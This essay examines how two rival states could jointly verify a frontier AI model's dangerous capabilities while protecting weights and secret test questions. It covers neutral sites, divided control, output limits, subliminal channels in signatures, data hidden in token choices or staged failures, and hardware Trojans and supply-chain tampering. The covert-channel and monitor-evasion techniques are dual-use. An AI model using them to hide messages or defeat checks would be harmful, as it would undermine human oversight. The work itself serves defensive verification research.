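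In a paper with Chinese authors, Shih and colleagues discuss how the two countries could advance "mutually trusted R&D" on verification. This could be a useful step toward a shared site, which would need equipment that both states had examined, but it does not settle who would control access to the building.

The two states may find it harder to agree on the chips than on the host country. According to *If you can't trust then verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong, decades of arms control talks between the United States and Russia never produced a chip design that both could trust, although each was willing to trust its own. The states could each install a rack at the neutral site and compare the test scores. But one state's model weights would then be on the other's chips, where a hidden flaw could expose them.

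### The designers' own doubts

Harack and colleagues believe that construction could start immediately, but they write that the main technical barriers are security problems with "no publicly-known robust solutions", and that letting two rivals verify the site makes those problems harder. They knew of no civilian AI data center that experts believed could withstand a serious attack by a capable state. A neutral test site would have to do so while admitting inspectors from two hostile governments.

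The air gap makes it hard for A and B to watch the site continuously, because cameras and sensors have to send their data somewhere. If the monitoring system is also cut off from the outside, the two states can't easily tell whether someone has tampered with it. A wired site could allow a few specified signals out, but this would create a permanent channel that either state might try to exploit. Guards could instead report in person when they change shifts, but then the states would again depend on people, whose memories can't be wiped.

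The Oxford team left open whether anyone can build the site, and called the answer "a major crux for the future of AI verification". It estimated that a crash program could make a few key data centers verifiable in about a year, and that broader coverage would take one to three years of intense work. In April 2026, Harack still described the secure neutral site as a potential solution. He thought existing enclaves were probably good enough for checking commercial models. For state secrets, he thought it might be foolhardy to assume that the United States or China would not break them.

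## The view that control can be divided on one state's own ground

A shared site abroad needs a willing host country and a building that two hostile governments have both inspected. Some researchers would avoid these requirements by putting the rack on one rival's territory and splitting control over it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a simple version, the "trusted cluster", which works like one room inside another. State B supplies the computers, guards them and runs them in the inner room. State A controls the outer room and decides what may pass in or out. The paper does not specify which country should hold the cluster, but A's territory is the natural choice because A must control everything around the machines.

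B would load its questions onto the machines before A brought in its weights. B's staff would run the test, and A would release the score after checking that it was no longer than agreed. Since B's staff could read the weights on their own machines, A would rely on walls and guards, not an enclave, to stop the weights from leaving.

### What each layer stops

| Layer | Who controls it | Attack it makes harder | Remaining risk, and who bears it |
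|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying the machines | B | A plants a part before delivery | B may have hidden a transmitter in them (A) |
| Guarding and running the machines | B | A opens a case or swaps a board | A could force its way in (B) |
| Shielding the outer room | A | Radio signals or hidden wires carry the weights out | The shield may have a gap (A); A can still listen from inside it (B) |
| Searching and supervising B's staff | A | Someone leaves with a storage drive or displays data they shouldn't | A guard may take a bribe, and staff remember what they see (A) |
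| Limiting the output | A | B copies the weights through the official channel | A few stolen bits may get through (A); A could block or alter the score (B) |

The shield may have to be a large Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. It protects A's weights from a receiver outside the building, but it doesn't protect B's questions from a receiver A has put in the outer room, so B would need a second shield around the inner room. A would also supply the electricity and cooling, which none of these layers covers.

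*Verifying International Agreements on AI* accepts that someone might bribe a guard, but argues that a model owner already runs this risk in its own data centers. This comparison slightly understates the design's risk, because A's guards would be watching a rival's staff rather than A's own employees. Those staff would have the weights on their machines and might work for an intelligence service.

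B also has to choose its chips. A's software may run properly only on accelerators that B doesn't trust. The paper suggests that A could convert its code for B's hardware, or that B could use the suspect accelerators alongside host processors and network chips from its own suppliers. B could also imitate A's accelerator in software, but an expert interviewed for the paper estimated that this would be around 10,000 times slower, which would stretch a one-day test to about 27 years.

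### What a limit on output protects

An egress limit protects large secrets much better than small ones, because the time needed to steal a secret is its size divided by the channel's speed. The trillion-weight model is 8 × 10¹² bits, a test set of 500 questions of 500 characters each is 2 million bits, and an encryption key is often only 256 bits.

| Speed of the channel | Full copy of the weights | Test set | 256-bit key |
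|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 2 milliseconds | Under a microsecond |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 2 seconds | Under a millisecond |
| 1 kilobit per second | About 250 years | 33 minutes | A quarter of a second |
| 1 bit per second | About 250,000 years | 23 days | About 4 minutes |

Limiting the total output makes more sense than limiting the speed. Over a one-day test, a channel of 1 kilobit per second could carry 86 million bits, which is about one part in 93,000 of the weights but enough for 43 copies of the test set. Small leaks can also hurt A. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that a few kilobytes could reveal an algorithm or some training data.

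A's limit on the official channel doesn't protect B's questions from A, because A is stationed at the exit. The risk to B is any signal that escapes from the inner room. At just 1 bit per second, A could collect about 21 of the 500 questions in a day.

A leak of the key is dangerous if B has an encrypted copy of the weights. B could copy the file while a courier carried it across a border, then store it until the key leaked. A quarter-second leak would then give B as much as 250 years of copying. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes avoiding this risk by keeping even encrypted data inside the monitored facility. A neutral site that relies on couriers lacks that protection.

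### Three machines that check each other

Cankaya's system is mainly for monitoring A's whole data center. Devices on the network cables compute hashes of the traffic, and B receives only the hashes. B can later pick some at random and require A to produce the data behind them. A feeds that data into a sealed evaluation room inside the same data center, where computers check it and release a short finding.

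This could help B check whether A has submitted the model it really uses, which the trusted cluster leaves open. If one in a thousand of A's records were false, checking 3,000 at random would give B a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false record. The drawback for A is that B's devices would stay on its cables long after the test.

A and B could adapt the evaluation room for their test. It would hold at least three small clusters: one that A trusts, one that B trusts and one that a third party trusts. The clusters would come from different suppliers and run different software, so one flaw would be unlikely to affect them all. Each would receive the same inputs, and a result could leave the room only if every cluster produced it. Cankaya thinks the room might need only three racks of servers.

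No processor has to satisfy both states. The parts that do are much simpler, such as an optical splitter, which sends light from one glass fiber into two. Inspectors can examine the splitter under a microscope, and it contains no software. The result would leave the room like this:

1. A splitter gives A an exact copy of whatever B's machine is sending.
2. A's equipment receives the signal and sends the same bits again with its own laser, on its own schedule. This removes any message that B's machine hid in the timing or shape of the light pulses.
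3. Another splitter returns a copy to B's machine, which checks that A has not changed the bits.

Step 3 addresses the risk that A might alter the score. Either state can still stop the result by making its machine disagree. Each deliberate failure can also send one bit, so Cankaya wants the states to agree in advance on how many failures they will tolerate. In this room, even fewer than ten leaked bits could matter.

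The system fits B's secret questions less well. Cankaya designed the room to check data that A already has, so it is safe for A's machine to receive all of it. If all three clusters receive the same inputs in A and B's test, B's questions go onto a machine that A chose, in a building that A owns. The air gap and the guards would have to keep A from recovering them during the test and afterwards. Cankaya is stricter about leakage to B, and allows practically none.

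### The seismic stations and the hidden message

American weapons scientists worked on a similar problem during the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating limits on nuclear tests. A state could muffle a small underground explosion by setting it off in a cavity. Detecting such tests would require seismic stations 100 to 1,000 kilometers apart, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* (1989). In a country as large as the Soviet Union, the stations would have to be inside its borders. Sandia built an unattended station for this kind of monitoring in under 18 months.

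The United States would need to know that the readings came from its own instrument and that nobody had changed them, while the Soviet Union would need to know that the station was sending only seismic readings. Ordinary encryption could satisfy the Americans, but it would leave the Soviets passing on messages they couldn't read.

Gustavus Simmons, who worked on this at Sandia, called the answer authentication without secrecy. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons 1985) illustrates it with a 48-bit reading followed by 16 zeros. The station encrypts all 64 bits with a secret key. The host gets a different key that can decrypt messages but not create them, so it can read each one before letting it out. A message made up by the host would have a one in 65,536 chance of decrypting to something that ends in 16 zeros.

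Simmons then found that the station's builder could cheat by choosing a scheme in which every reading has two scrambled forms that unscramble to the same text. The host would see a correct reading either way, but the choice of form would send the station's owner one extra bit. Simmons called this a subliminal channel, and showed that digital signatures could contain a much larger one.

In one scheme, by Taher Elgamal, the signer picks a new random number for every signature. Simmons replaced that number with a secret message. Here is an example with tiny numbers, in which the private key is 3, the open message is 1 and the hidden message is 9:

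1. The signer raises 2 to the power of the hidden message. 2⁹ is 512, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 11. The first half of the signature is 6.
2. The signer looks for a second half that makes 3 × 6 + 9 × (second half) end in the same digit as the open message. The answer is 7, since 18 + 63 = 81.
3. The host checks the signature (6, 7) with the public key and finds it valid.
4. An accomplice who knows the private key looks for the digit that makes 3 × 6 + (digit) × 7 end in 1. Only 9 works, so the accomplice has the hidden message.

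Real signatures use far larger numbers, and in the schemes that Simmons examined, a signature could hide as much information as the open message contained. The accomplice needs the private key, but a state that both builds the station and receives its messages can supply it.

In *The history of subliminal channels*, Simmons (1998) traces their discovery to a 1978 American plan that would have let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The messages needed signatures that the Soviets could check and the Americans could not forge. Ten hidden bits would have been enough to identify any one silo.

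The same trick could defeat a one-bit limit in A and B's test. Suppose B's machine sends a verdict of "pass" and signs it so B knows it is genuine. The verdict is one bit, but the signature may be hundreds of bits long, enough to hold a 256-bit key. A would have to count the signature as output too, and make sure that B's machine didn't choose the random number inside it.

### Random numbers that neither side chooses

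Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) solve a similar problem for network traffic in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. They designed a gateway for the cables between a data center and the outside world. A sender can hide information in some fields of a network packet, such as port numbers and padding. The gateway overwrites these fields and sends the packets on a fixed schedule.

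Some of the fields have to be random for security, so the gateway uses a digital coin flip. A's device and B's device each commit to a number before seeing the other's, then both reveal their numbers and the gateway combines them. Neither state can steer the result as long as the other picks its number at random. Splitters let both states check that the gateway used the agreed value.

The gateway is meant to stop A from secretly sending out the results of forbidden work. A and B would also need to use it in the other direction, to stop B's machines from sending out A's weights. The estimates of what still gets through are useful in both cases.

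The largest leak is through the model's own answers. A checker can rerun the model and compare the results, but small rounding differences between runs leave some freedom in word choice, which can hide about 0.1 bits of data per token (a word or part of one). Cankaya and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, 200,000 accelerators each producing 2,000 tokens per second would leak 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

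A test rack is much smaller, with 72 accelerators, and the same assumptions give a channel of about 14 kilobits per second. At that rate, stealing the weights would take nearly 18 years, but stealing the test set would take a little over two minutes. These figures apply only if the full answers leave the room. Keeping the answers inside and releasing only a score closes the channel almost completely.

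Fake breakdowns are a slower way to leak data. The gateway paper assumes one hardware failure per 50,000 hours of accelerator use, or about 96 a day in the large data center. A cheat could send about 13 bits per failure by choosing when each answer breaks off. That adds up to roughly 1,200 bits a day, enough for four encryption keys. A rack of 72 accelerators should fail only about once a month, so several failures during a one-day test would look suspicious.

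Cankaya and colleagues think blocking every last bit is probably futile. They assume that the gateway is the only way out of the building, and leave radio, power-line and heat signals to other defenses. They have not built the device, but expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months.

Some of the parts are now in trials. Amodo, an engineering firm, is building a pilot with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid Computing, a startup, has set up H100 servers for a government-funded team to attack, and the team publishes its results even when a defense fails. These projects test monitoring equipment but not shared control of a room by two rival states.

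### Cheaper than a neutral site, and easier to seize

Dividing control at home should be cheaper and quicker than building abroad, because the states could use an existing data center and would not have to negotiate with a host. Cankaya wants the monitoring equipment to cost less than 10 percent of the hardware it watches, ideally less than 1 percent, and to be ready within weeks or months. These are only targets, but the Oxford team expected even a crash program to take about a year. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that a model owner may trust inspectors from a third party more, but that such a body could take longer to set up and would lack a great power's intelligence services.

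The main weakness is that the host can seize the hardware. Cankaya's defenses assume that each state wants its cheating to stay secret, so even a moderate chance of detection may deter cheating. These defenses do little against a government that has decided to leave the agreement and sends soldiers into the room. B's guards could protest, and perhaps destroy some drives, but they could not keep control of a building in A's country.

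The harm from a seizure depends on what the equipment holds. If the Soviet Union had seized an American seismic station, it would have gained an instrument and perhaps a signing key, and the United States would have noticed at once that the readings had stopped. If A seized the test rack, it could also get B's questions. B could reduce the loss by bringing the questions in only for the test and removing them right after. A would risk a worse loss if the rack were on B's territory, because B can write new questions but A cannot make stolen weights secret again.

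## The view that the model should never leave its owner's hands

The neutral site and the trusted cluster both put A's weights in a room with people who work for B. Opponents of any shared site argue that A should never agree to this. B's intelligence service would know in advance where and when A's best model would arrive, and could spend years preparing to steal it. A would probably lose more from the theft than it could gain from a good test score.

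### Guarding weights from the most capable states

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. The levels draw on interviews with 32 experts, including government specialists and AI company staff.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders such as a disgruntled employee |
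| 4 | Leading state agencies, in operations they can run more than 100 times a year |
| 5 | The most capable states, in the handful of operations they care about most |

Stealing a rival's best model from a shared site would be a top-priority operation for a state, which is level 5 on RAND's scale. In 2024 RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve level 5 security. Some of its experts thought level 3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could do much to hinder a level 5 operation.

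Later work is more hopeful. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, drafted requirements for stopping the equivalent of 1,000 experts with several years and up to $1 billion. They want AI companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national American effort to get there. In August, RAND went further in *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), concluding that developers could now use proven technology to build level 5 sites for running finished models. The design splits the system into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. It has few outside connections, fixed software and little physical access. This conclusion still rests on a plan, and RAND recommends detailed design and prototypes as the next step.

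Keeping the software fixed and the connections few would cause little difficulty at a test site, which runs one agreed program for a few days. Restricting access would be harder. Under the draft standard, only people with the owner's highest clearance may enter the protected area unescorted, and they must go in pairs. The owner interviews them and their references first. A could not vet B's guards this way, since B would choose guards whom B trusts. RAND's 2024 benchmark also calls for hardware that the owner developed itself or bought from an extremely reliable source, and A and B would probably disagree about which sources are reliable.

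A thief can also target the least protected copy of a model, as RAND warned in 2024. The added risk from a second copy therefore depends on how well A guards the first. *Security*, a May 2025 talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing level 2 and moving toward level 3. Security has probably improved since then. But if A's data center is still at level 3, B may already be able to steal the model there, and a well-guarded shared site would add less risk. The argument for keeping the weights at home is strongest when A can protect the model from other states.

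That may well be the model B most wants to test. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their standard mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research. They expect such a company's best models to be worth more for internal research than for sale to customers.

### Four ways to test without moving the weights

| Method | What A exposes | Who sees B's questions | Why B might doubt the result |
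|---|---|---|---|
| B tests remotely through an interface | The answers | A | A chooses which model answers |
| B's evaluators visit A's premises | The answers, and whatever the visitors notice | A, whose machines process them | A controls the machines |
| Each state tests its own model | Its methods and a reported score | Nobody outside B, which doesn't use them | B has only A's word |
| A supplies a cryptographic proof | The answers | A | A may use a different model elsewhere |

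Outside evaluators usually work remotely. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) compares three degrees of access. With black-box access, evaluators see only the model's answers and sometimes its written reasoning. Safety filters can hide the model's abilities, and query limits can make the results statistically weak. Gray-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. White-box access lets evaluators examine the model's internal workings in full and retrain it.

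Fuller access makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but someone who collects enough of the model's word probabilities can work out details of its size and architecture. Evaluators are also often short of time. Apollo Research and the UK's AI institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

These difficulties arise even between partners. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven security risks of outside testing, including theft of the model, stolen login details and persistent access. The study covers independent evaluators but not government regulators. Giving access to a rival government would be much more dangerous, since it may want the weights as much as the test result.

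Remote testing may also be impossible for the models that matter most. Thiergart and colleagues would keep level 5 models on a network with no outside connections, so A could not give B an interface without breaking its own security. B would have to send people instead.

B's evaluators could visit A's data center, enter their questions there and leave with a score. Charnock and colleagues note that other industries routinely use on-site review rooms, escorts and personnel screening. But visitors may learn more than the score. RAND's 2024 report notes that an engineer can carry a model's architecture in their head. A later RAND report describes the techniques and know-how behind AI progress as far harder to contain than weights, because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise.

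B would lose the secrecy of its questions, since A's machines have to process them. An enclave could hide them, as in Google's pilot, but A would have sole physical access to the hardware. B could write new questions for every test, but that would not help if an earlier question had already revealed what B knows about attacking power grids.

If each state tests its own model, neither has to show the other more than it chooses to report. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls his version of this "AI safety in parallel". Each government would reduce risks at home for its own reasons, and the two would compare approaches. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus. He thinks conversations can show whether officials on the other side understand a risk and have worked on it, but can't guarantee that they will act. Even sharing methods needs care,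 because working out how to test for a dangerous ability can come close to working out how to build it.

This substitute is the easiest to start with but the weakest as verification, because B never gets to put its secret questions to A's model.

### What a cryptographic proof could replace

A zero-knowledge proof would give B better evidence without requiring B to trust A's chips. A would commit to its weights, as in the Oxford design, and then compute a proof that those weights produced each answer.

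Speed is still the obstacle. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that such tools probably had to become more efficient on large computations before evaluators could rely on them at scale. If proving an answer took a thousand times as long as producing it, a 10-second answer would take nearly three hours to prove, and a thousand such answers, proved one after another, would take about 116 days.

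B could ask for proofs of only some answers, choosing which ones after A had committed to them all. If A had used a tamer model for one answer in ten, checking 30 at random would catch it about 96 percent of the time, and the proofs would take three and a half days. B could also pick the answers that looked most suspicious. Checking only some answers helps less with a long hacking exercise, where one answer may involve hours of work by the model.

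The proof protects A's weights and the accuracy of the answers, but not B's questions. A has to see the questions to run the model, unless it uses cryptography that computes on encrypted data, which is also slow. The proof also does not show that A uses the same weights outside the test.

### The Huawei center in Banbury

Britain has long examined a foreign company's secrets without taking them from the company. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, England, in 2010. It looks for security flaws in the equipment that Huawei, a Chinese company, supplies to British telephone networks. Huawei provides the source code, the human-readable form of the software.

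Huawei owned the center, but the British government decided who could work there. Verdict reported that Oliver Dowden, then the minister responsible, explained the arrangement in 2020. He said the center remained legally part of Huawei to protect the company's intellectual property, while Britain's intelligence agency GCHQ vetted the staff. The center had 39 staff at the end of that year, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021*. They needed the same clearance as members of the intelligence services, and recruits worked under escort until they got it. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. Outside auditors checked every year that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering.

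The center was good at finding flaws. In 2018 it reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British network operators. The National Cyber Security Centre blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not think the Chinese state had caused them.

The center had much more trouble showing that British networks were running the code its staff had read. Telephone equipment runs a binary, a version of the software that a computer has translated from the source code. To check, the center had to build the binary itself and compare it with the one Huawei shipped.

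In 2018 the HCSEC Oversight Board described two problems. Huawei's headquarters had been sending the center only part of its source code, and when it sent the code again, every new package contained more. Huawei also could not reliably build the same binary twice. In a pilot of four products, only one produced a match. The next year the board reported that no British operator had been able to install the matching version, and the board still could not be confident that the center was reading the code in use.

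By 2020 the center had matched eight product builds. But the HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) called this a "bespoke project" and doubted that Huawei could keep it up, because the matches did not come routinely from its production process. In its 2021 report, the board again counted eight builds and said progress was in line with expectations. By then Huawei had promised matching binaries for all official releases of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020.

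A and B would have an easier file to compare, because a model's weights don't need compiling and a hash shows at once whether two copies are identical. B would find it harder to establish which copy a machine was using when it answered. Britain needed years to establish a similar link for a few products, even with a cooperative company and its own vetted staff. Britain could also tell operators to stop buying Huawei's equipment, whereas B may not buy anything from A.

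American sanctions disrupted the center too. In 2019 the United States put Huawei's British business on a trade blacklist, which delayed some of the center's tools and equipment. Huawei moved the center into a new company in November 2020 to keep it operating. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* later reported that the government had published no annual report since 2021. The government has since ended the oversight board and put the work under departmental governance, according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*.

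The rooms where Microsoft and Huawei let governments read source code are a simpler precedent. B could use such a room to read the software that runs A's model. B would learn almost nothing from reading the weights, because they are only numbers. It would also still have to confirm that A's machines were running the software it had read.

### Models that are already public

The best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are Chinese. The United States can test them on its own machines with secret questions, without China's permission. RAND noted in 2024 that guarding a particular copy is pointless once a model is public. Only the questions and the result still need protection.

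China might not believe a bad score from an American laboratory, especially if the questions stayed secret. A neutral laboratory could download the same model and repeat the test. The United States would have to trust it with the questions, but China would have no secret weights to lose. This could be a low-risk way to try out a shared site before either state brought a secret model there.

China cannot do the same with the leading American models, which are closed. A shared site for released models would therefore put American weights at risk in return for access to Chinese models that the United States may already have. That gives Washington a particular reason to keep its weights at home. To test unreleased models, however, each state would need the other's cooperation.

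### What B cannot see from outside

Supporters of joint custody reply that B can't tell which model is answering over a remote connection. A could send B's questions to a tamer model, add a filter, or have staff rewrite dangerous answers. If the model is on sale, B could secretly buy ordinary access, ask some of the same questions, and compare the answers. That might catch a crude substitution, but A could avoid detection by switching models only when a question looked dangerous. If the model is unreleased, B has nothing to compare the answers with. Visiting A's premises doesn't solve this, because A still controls the machine.

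A shared site alone has a similar gap, since A could deliver the wrong weights. The Oxford design closes this gap by having B's inspectors visit A's own data center, but many opponents of a shared site would presumably reject those inspections too.

Even so, B could learn something from a remote test. A has little reason to make its own model look more dangerous than it is, so B could usually believe a failing result, though it would have much less reason to believe a passing one. Remote testing could therefore help the two states find dangers that both want to fix, but it would be poor evidence that A was keeping to a limit it wanted to break.

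## Whether the hardware can be trusted when it arrives

A shared site would give B better evidence than a remote test only if nobody had altered the machines before the guards took over.

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys the ways to attack a chip between its design and the end of manufacturing, along with the known defenses, and finds that no single technique gives enough protection. Harack, who led the Oxford work on neutral sites, is one of its four authors. Cankaya and colleagues, who cite the survey, take this finding to apply to a highly capable adversary, as A and B would be to each other. They list three of the attacks: malicious circuit blocks bought from another company, changes to the chemical treatment of the silicon, and a substitute chip inside the package. No update can repair any of these once the chip is in use.

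Ilhan and colleagues recommend combining several checks and reserving the strictest for the chips where an attack would do the most harm, which would surely include the accelerators in A and B's rack. They also suggest neutral verification authorities and ways for manufacturers to share data without revealing trade secrets.

### From the design to the loading dock

| Step | Who could alter the hardware | A change that would help a thief or a cheat | Available check |
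|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The designer, or a supplier of design software or circuit blocks | Predictable random numbers, so that an outsider can guess the keys | Independent review of the design files |
| Fabrication | The factory, one employee, or someone who intercepts the layout file | A hidden trigger that turns off memory protection | Factory inspections; microscopes |
| Packaging | The packaging plant or the memory supplier | A substitute chip that signs false attestations | X-rays; chip identity numbers |
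| Board assembly | The assembler or a parts supplier | A transmitter inside a power component | Comparison with a reference board |
| Firmware | Whoever can sign updates | Code that copies secrets or misreports the software | Comparison with a hash that both states produced |
| Shipping | Carriers, customs officers, intelligence agencies | An added part, or a different machine | Seals, escorts, signed handovers |

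The designer has the most freedom to tamper with the hardware, because a flaw in the design also appears in the files that inspectors would use as their reference. A spy could also alter the design without the designer's knowledge. *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?* (2026) shows, on an open-source design system, how compromised design tools can alter a chip's design and the stages that follow.

HiPEAC's *Cybersecurity integrity of hardware supply chains* explains that a finished design goes to the factory as a layout file, which the factory uses to make the masks that print the circuits. Designers can try to leave no room in the layout for a hardware Trojan, a malicious circuit hidden in a chip. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which 23 designers, in four teams, defended layouts for a 7-nanometer process against three attackers. Even the best layouts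 still had some exploitable weaknesses.

An attack at this stage may need only one person. A chip's layout consists largely of standard cells, which are small ready-made logic circuits arranged by the million. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, point out that someone with access to the layout files could replace one cell with another from the same library, and the rest of the factory would manufacture the change without noticing. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests inspecting chip factories, possibly with continuous monitoring, which is more practical because very few factories can make advanced chips. However, inspectors watching wafers being made would not see a cell changed in the layout files.

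Firmware, the basic software built into a device, measures itself during attestation, so a malicious version could report the hash of a clean one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests examining the memory that holds the first code the chip runs. A and B would also need a correct hash for comparison. If B doesn't trust the designer's figure, the two states could simulate a clean start-up together and record the resulting hash. They would have to revoke the designer's usual authority to approve new firmware, or the designer could change the code after the inspection.

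### Bugged typewriters and opened routers

States have altered each other's equipment in transit before. In 1984 the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, replaced the electronic equipment in the US embassy in Moscow and shipped the old equipment to the US to search it. X-rays revealed a bug inside a metal bar in an IBM Selectric typewriter. Investigators eventually found 16 bugged typewriters from the embassy and the consulate in Leningrad, the earliest dating from 1976. The Soviets had probably fitted the bugs while the typewriters were going through customs. Sensors in the bar detected magnetic changes as the typing mechanism moved, and a transmitter sent the keystrokes to a listening post in short radio bursts. The Soviets could switch the bugs off when American search teams visited.

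The United States has used the same method. An NSA document from 2010, which the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014, describes how agency staff intercepted routers and servers on their way to foreign targets, opened the boxes at a secret location, installed implants, repacked the equipment and sent it on. One photograph shows staff opening a box from the American manufacturer Cisco. Cisco later began sending some sensitive orders to addresses unconnected to the customer.

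Better records would make a swap harder. Cankaya's *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* describes a scheme in which every company in the supply chain signs a chip's identity number when it hands the chip over. According to SEMI's *Silicon Provenance* (2026), an AMD speaker at an industry conference proposed going further, with evidence of where a device came from, how it was built and whether anyone had altered it since. A and B could check the numbers against the factory's list when the crates arrive. This would expose a substitute chip with the wrong number, but not an implant elsewhere on the board. Checking identity numbers would also have missed the NSA's tampering, because its targets received the routers they had ordered.

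A and B would therefore need to seal the crates at the factory and have an escort from each state travel with them. They could also conceal the destination, as Cisco did. If they bought their accelerators through ordinary resellers, an attacker would have to alter many chips to be sure of reaching the right ones.

### What a microscope can find

To find a change inside a chip, inspectors would have to compare the chip with its design. Analysts usually do this by removing one layer at a time, photographing each with an electron microscope and joining the pictures. EDFA (2025), a magazine for chip-failure specialists, reports that the profession considers this a significant challenge for a full chip. It also describes a project that developed special tools to fully analyze 10-nanometer chips. The newest accelerators are from later, denser generations.

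The best-known trial of detecting manipulated chips used four chips from older generations. The researchers could not alter finished chips, so they changed the design files in 40 places and looked for differences between the files and the chips. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, they found 37 of the changes and wrongly flagged about 500 of more than 1.5 million cells. All three misses were on the most advanced chip, a 28-nanometer design.

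Dorschel and colleagues reanalyzed the same images with a better method and found all the changes. But they also found that some cells with opposite functions, such as one that passes on a signal and one that reverses it, can look the same or nearly the same from the back of the chip. They used such a pair to design a backdoor that would give an ordinary program full control of a small processor without showing up in the microscope images. These pairs were most common in the 28-nanometer library.

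More elaborate microscopy might distinguish some of the pairs by showing how the factory treated the silicon, but examining a whole chip this way would be expensive. Dorschel and colleagues propose that designers of sensitive chips avoid the ambiguous cells, which they can do with little loss of speed or space. A and B could require this for a future accelerator, but not for one already on sale.

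X-rays can pass through a chip without destroying it. Levi and Aeppli claimed in *The Naked Chip* (2022) that no hardware Trojan could hide from one X-ray method. The images have since become much sharper, with a record resolution of 4 nanometers, according to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*. That imaging took 40 hours, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips*. Fonseca, Levine and colleagues at the American standards agency NIST made a laboratory instrument about 20 times faster, as described in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026). *Nano-laminography with a transmission X-ray microscope* (2025) reports a quick scan of a flat chip at Argonne National Laboratory, using X-rays from a particle accelerator.

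The last column below estimates how long one instrument would need to image a chip of 800 square millimeters, about the size of Nvidia's H100. It assumes one minute per view at Argonne, where the detector covers about 43 by 32 micrometers at a time.

| Source | Area imaged | Resolution | Time taken | Whole accelerator chip at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nano-laminography with a transmission X-ray microscope* | About 1,400 square micrometers per view | 50 nanometers | Minutes | More than a year |
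| Fonseca and colleagues | About 250 square micrometers | 75–80 nanometers | Just over 10 hours | About 3,700 years |
| Paul Scherrer Institute | About 20 square micrometers | 4 nanometers | 40 hours | More than 180,000 years |

Fonseca and colleagues think two hours would have been enough for a similar picture, and Physics Today reports that an upgrade could in theory reduce the 40 hours to about one. Even then, the sharpest method would need more than 4,000 years. The fast scan at Argonne is too coarse, because the finest connections in a modern chip are visible only at a resolution of a few nanometers. The two slower tests also damaged the chip. The Swiss team cut out a piece less than 5 micrometers across, and the NIST team thinned its sample until only six layers of circuits remained.

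The capability also exists outside the West. *Sub-8-nm resolution AKB-mirror-based hard X-ray ptychography via generalized Wirtinger projections* (2026) reports experiments at HEPS, a new X-ray source near Beijing, though on a gold test pattern instead of a chip. Each state could probably examine samples in its own laboratory without relying on its rival's images.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that the inspectors could save time by scanning only certain parts of a chip, such as the security module that holds the keys. They could also take many copies of the chip and expose a different layer in each, so that several microscopes could work at once. Checking the security module would make attestation more trustworthy, but a Trojan elsewhere on the chip could still copy the weights after the enclave had decrypted them.

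### Choosing one and dismantling the others

Taking a chip apart ruins it, so A and B could never use the chips they had checked most thoroughly. Arms control researchers faced the same problem with equipment for inspecting nuclear warheads. In 2007, nuclear-armed Britain and non-nuclear Norway began studying together how an inspector could confirm that a closed container held a warhead without learning the warhead's design. They developed an information barrier, a device that measures the radiation from the container and shows only a green or a red light. In a 2009 exercise they swapped roles, with Norway playing the nuclear-armed state.

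In a warhead inspection, the host worries that the measuring device will record the warhead's secrets, and the inspectors worry that someone has rigged the device to give a passing result. Random selection can reassure both. The host supplies many identical devices, and the inspectors pick one at random for the measurement, then take some of the others home and dismantle them. If the host has rigged a few, it risks being caught and can't know whether the inspectors will use a rigged one for the measurement. The host keeps the device that measured the warhead, because it may contain secrets.

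Suppose A supplies 100 accelerators and has altered five. B chooses 20 at random to dismantle. For B to miss all five, each altered chip in turn has to be among the 80 that B leaves alone:

80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96 ≈ 0.32

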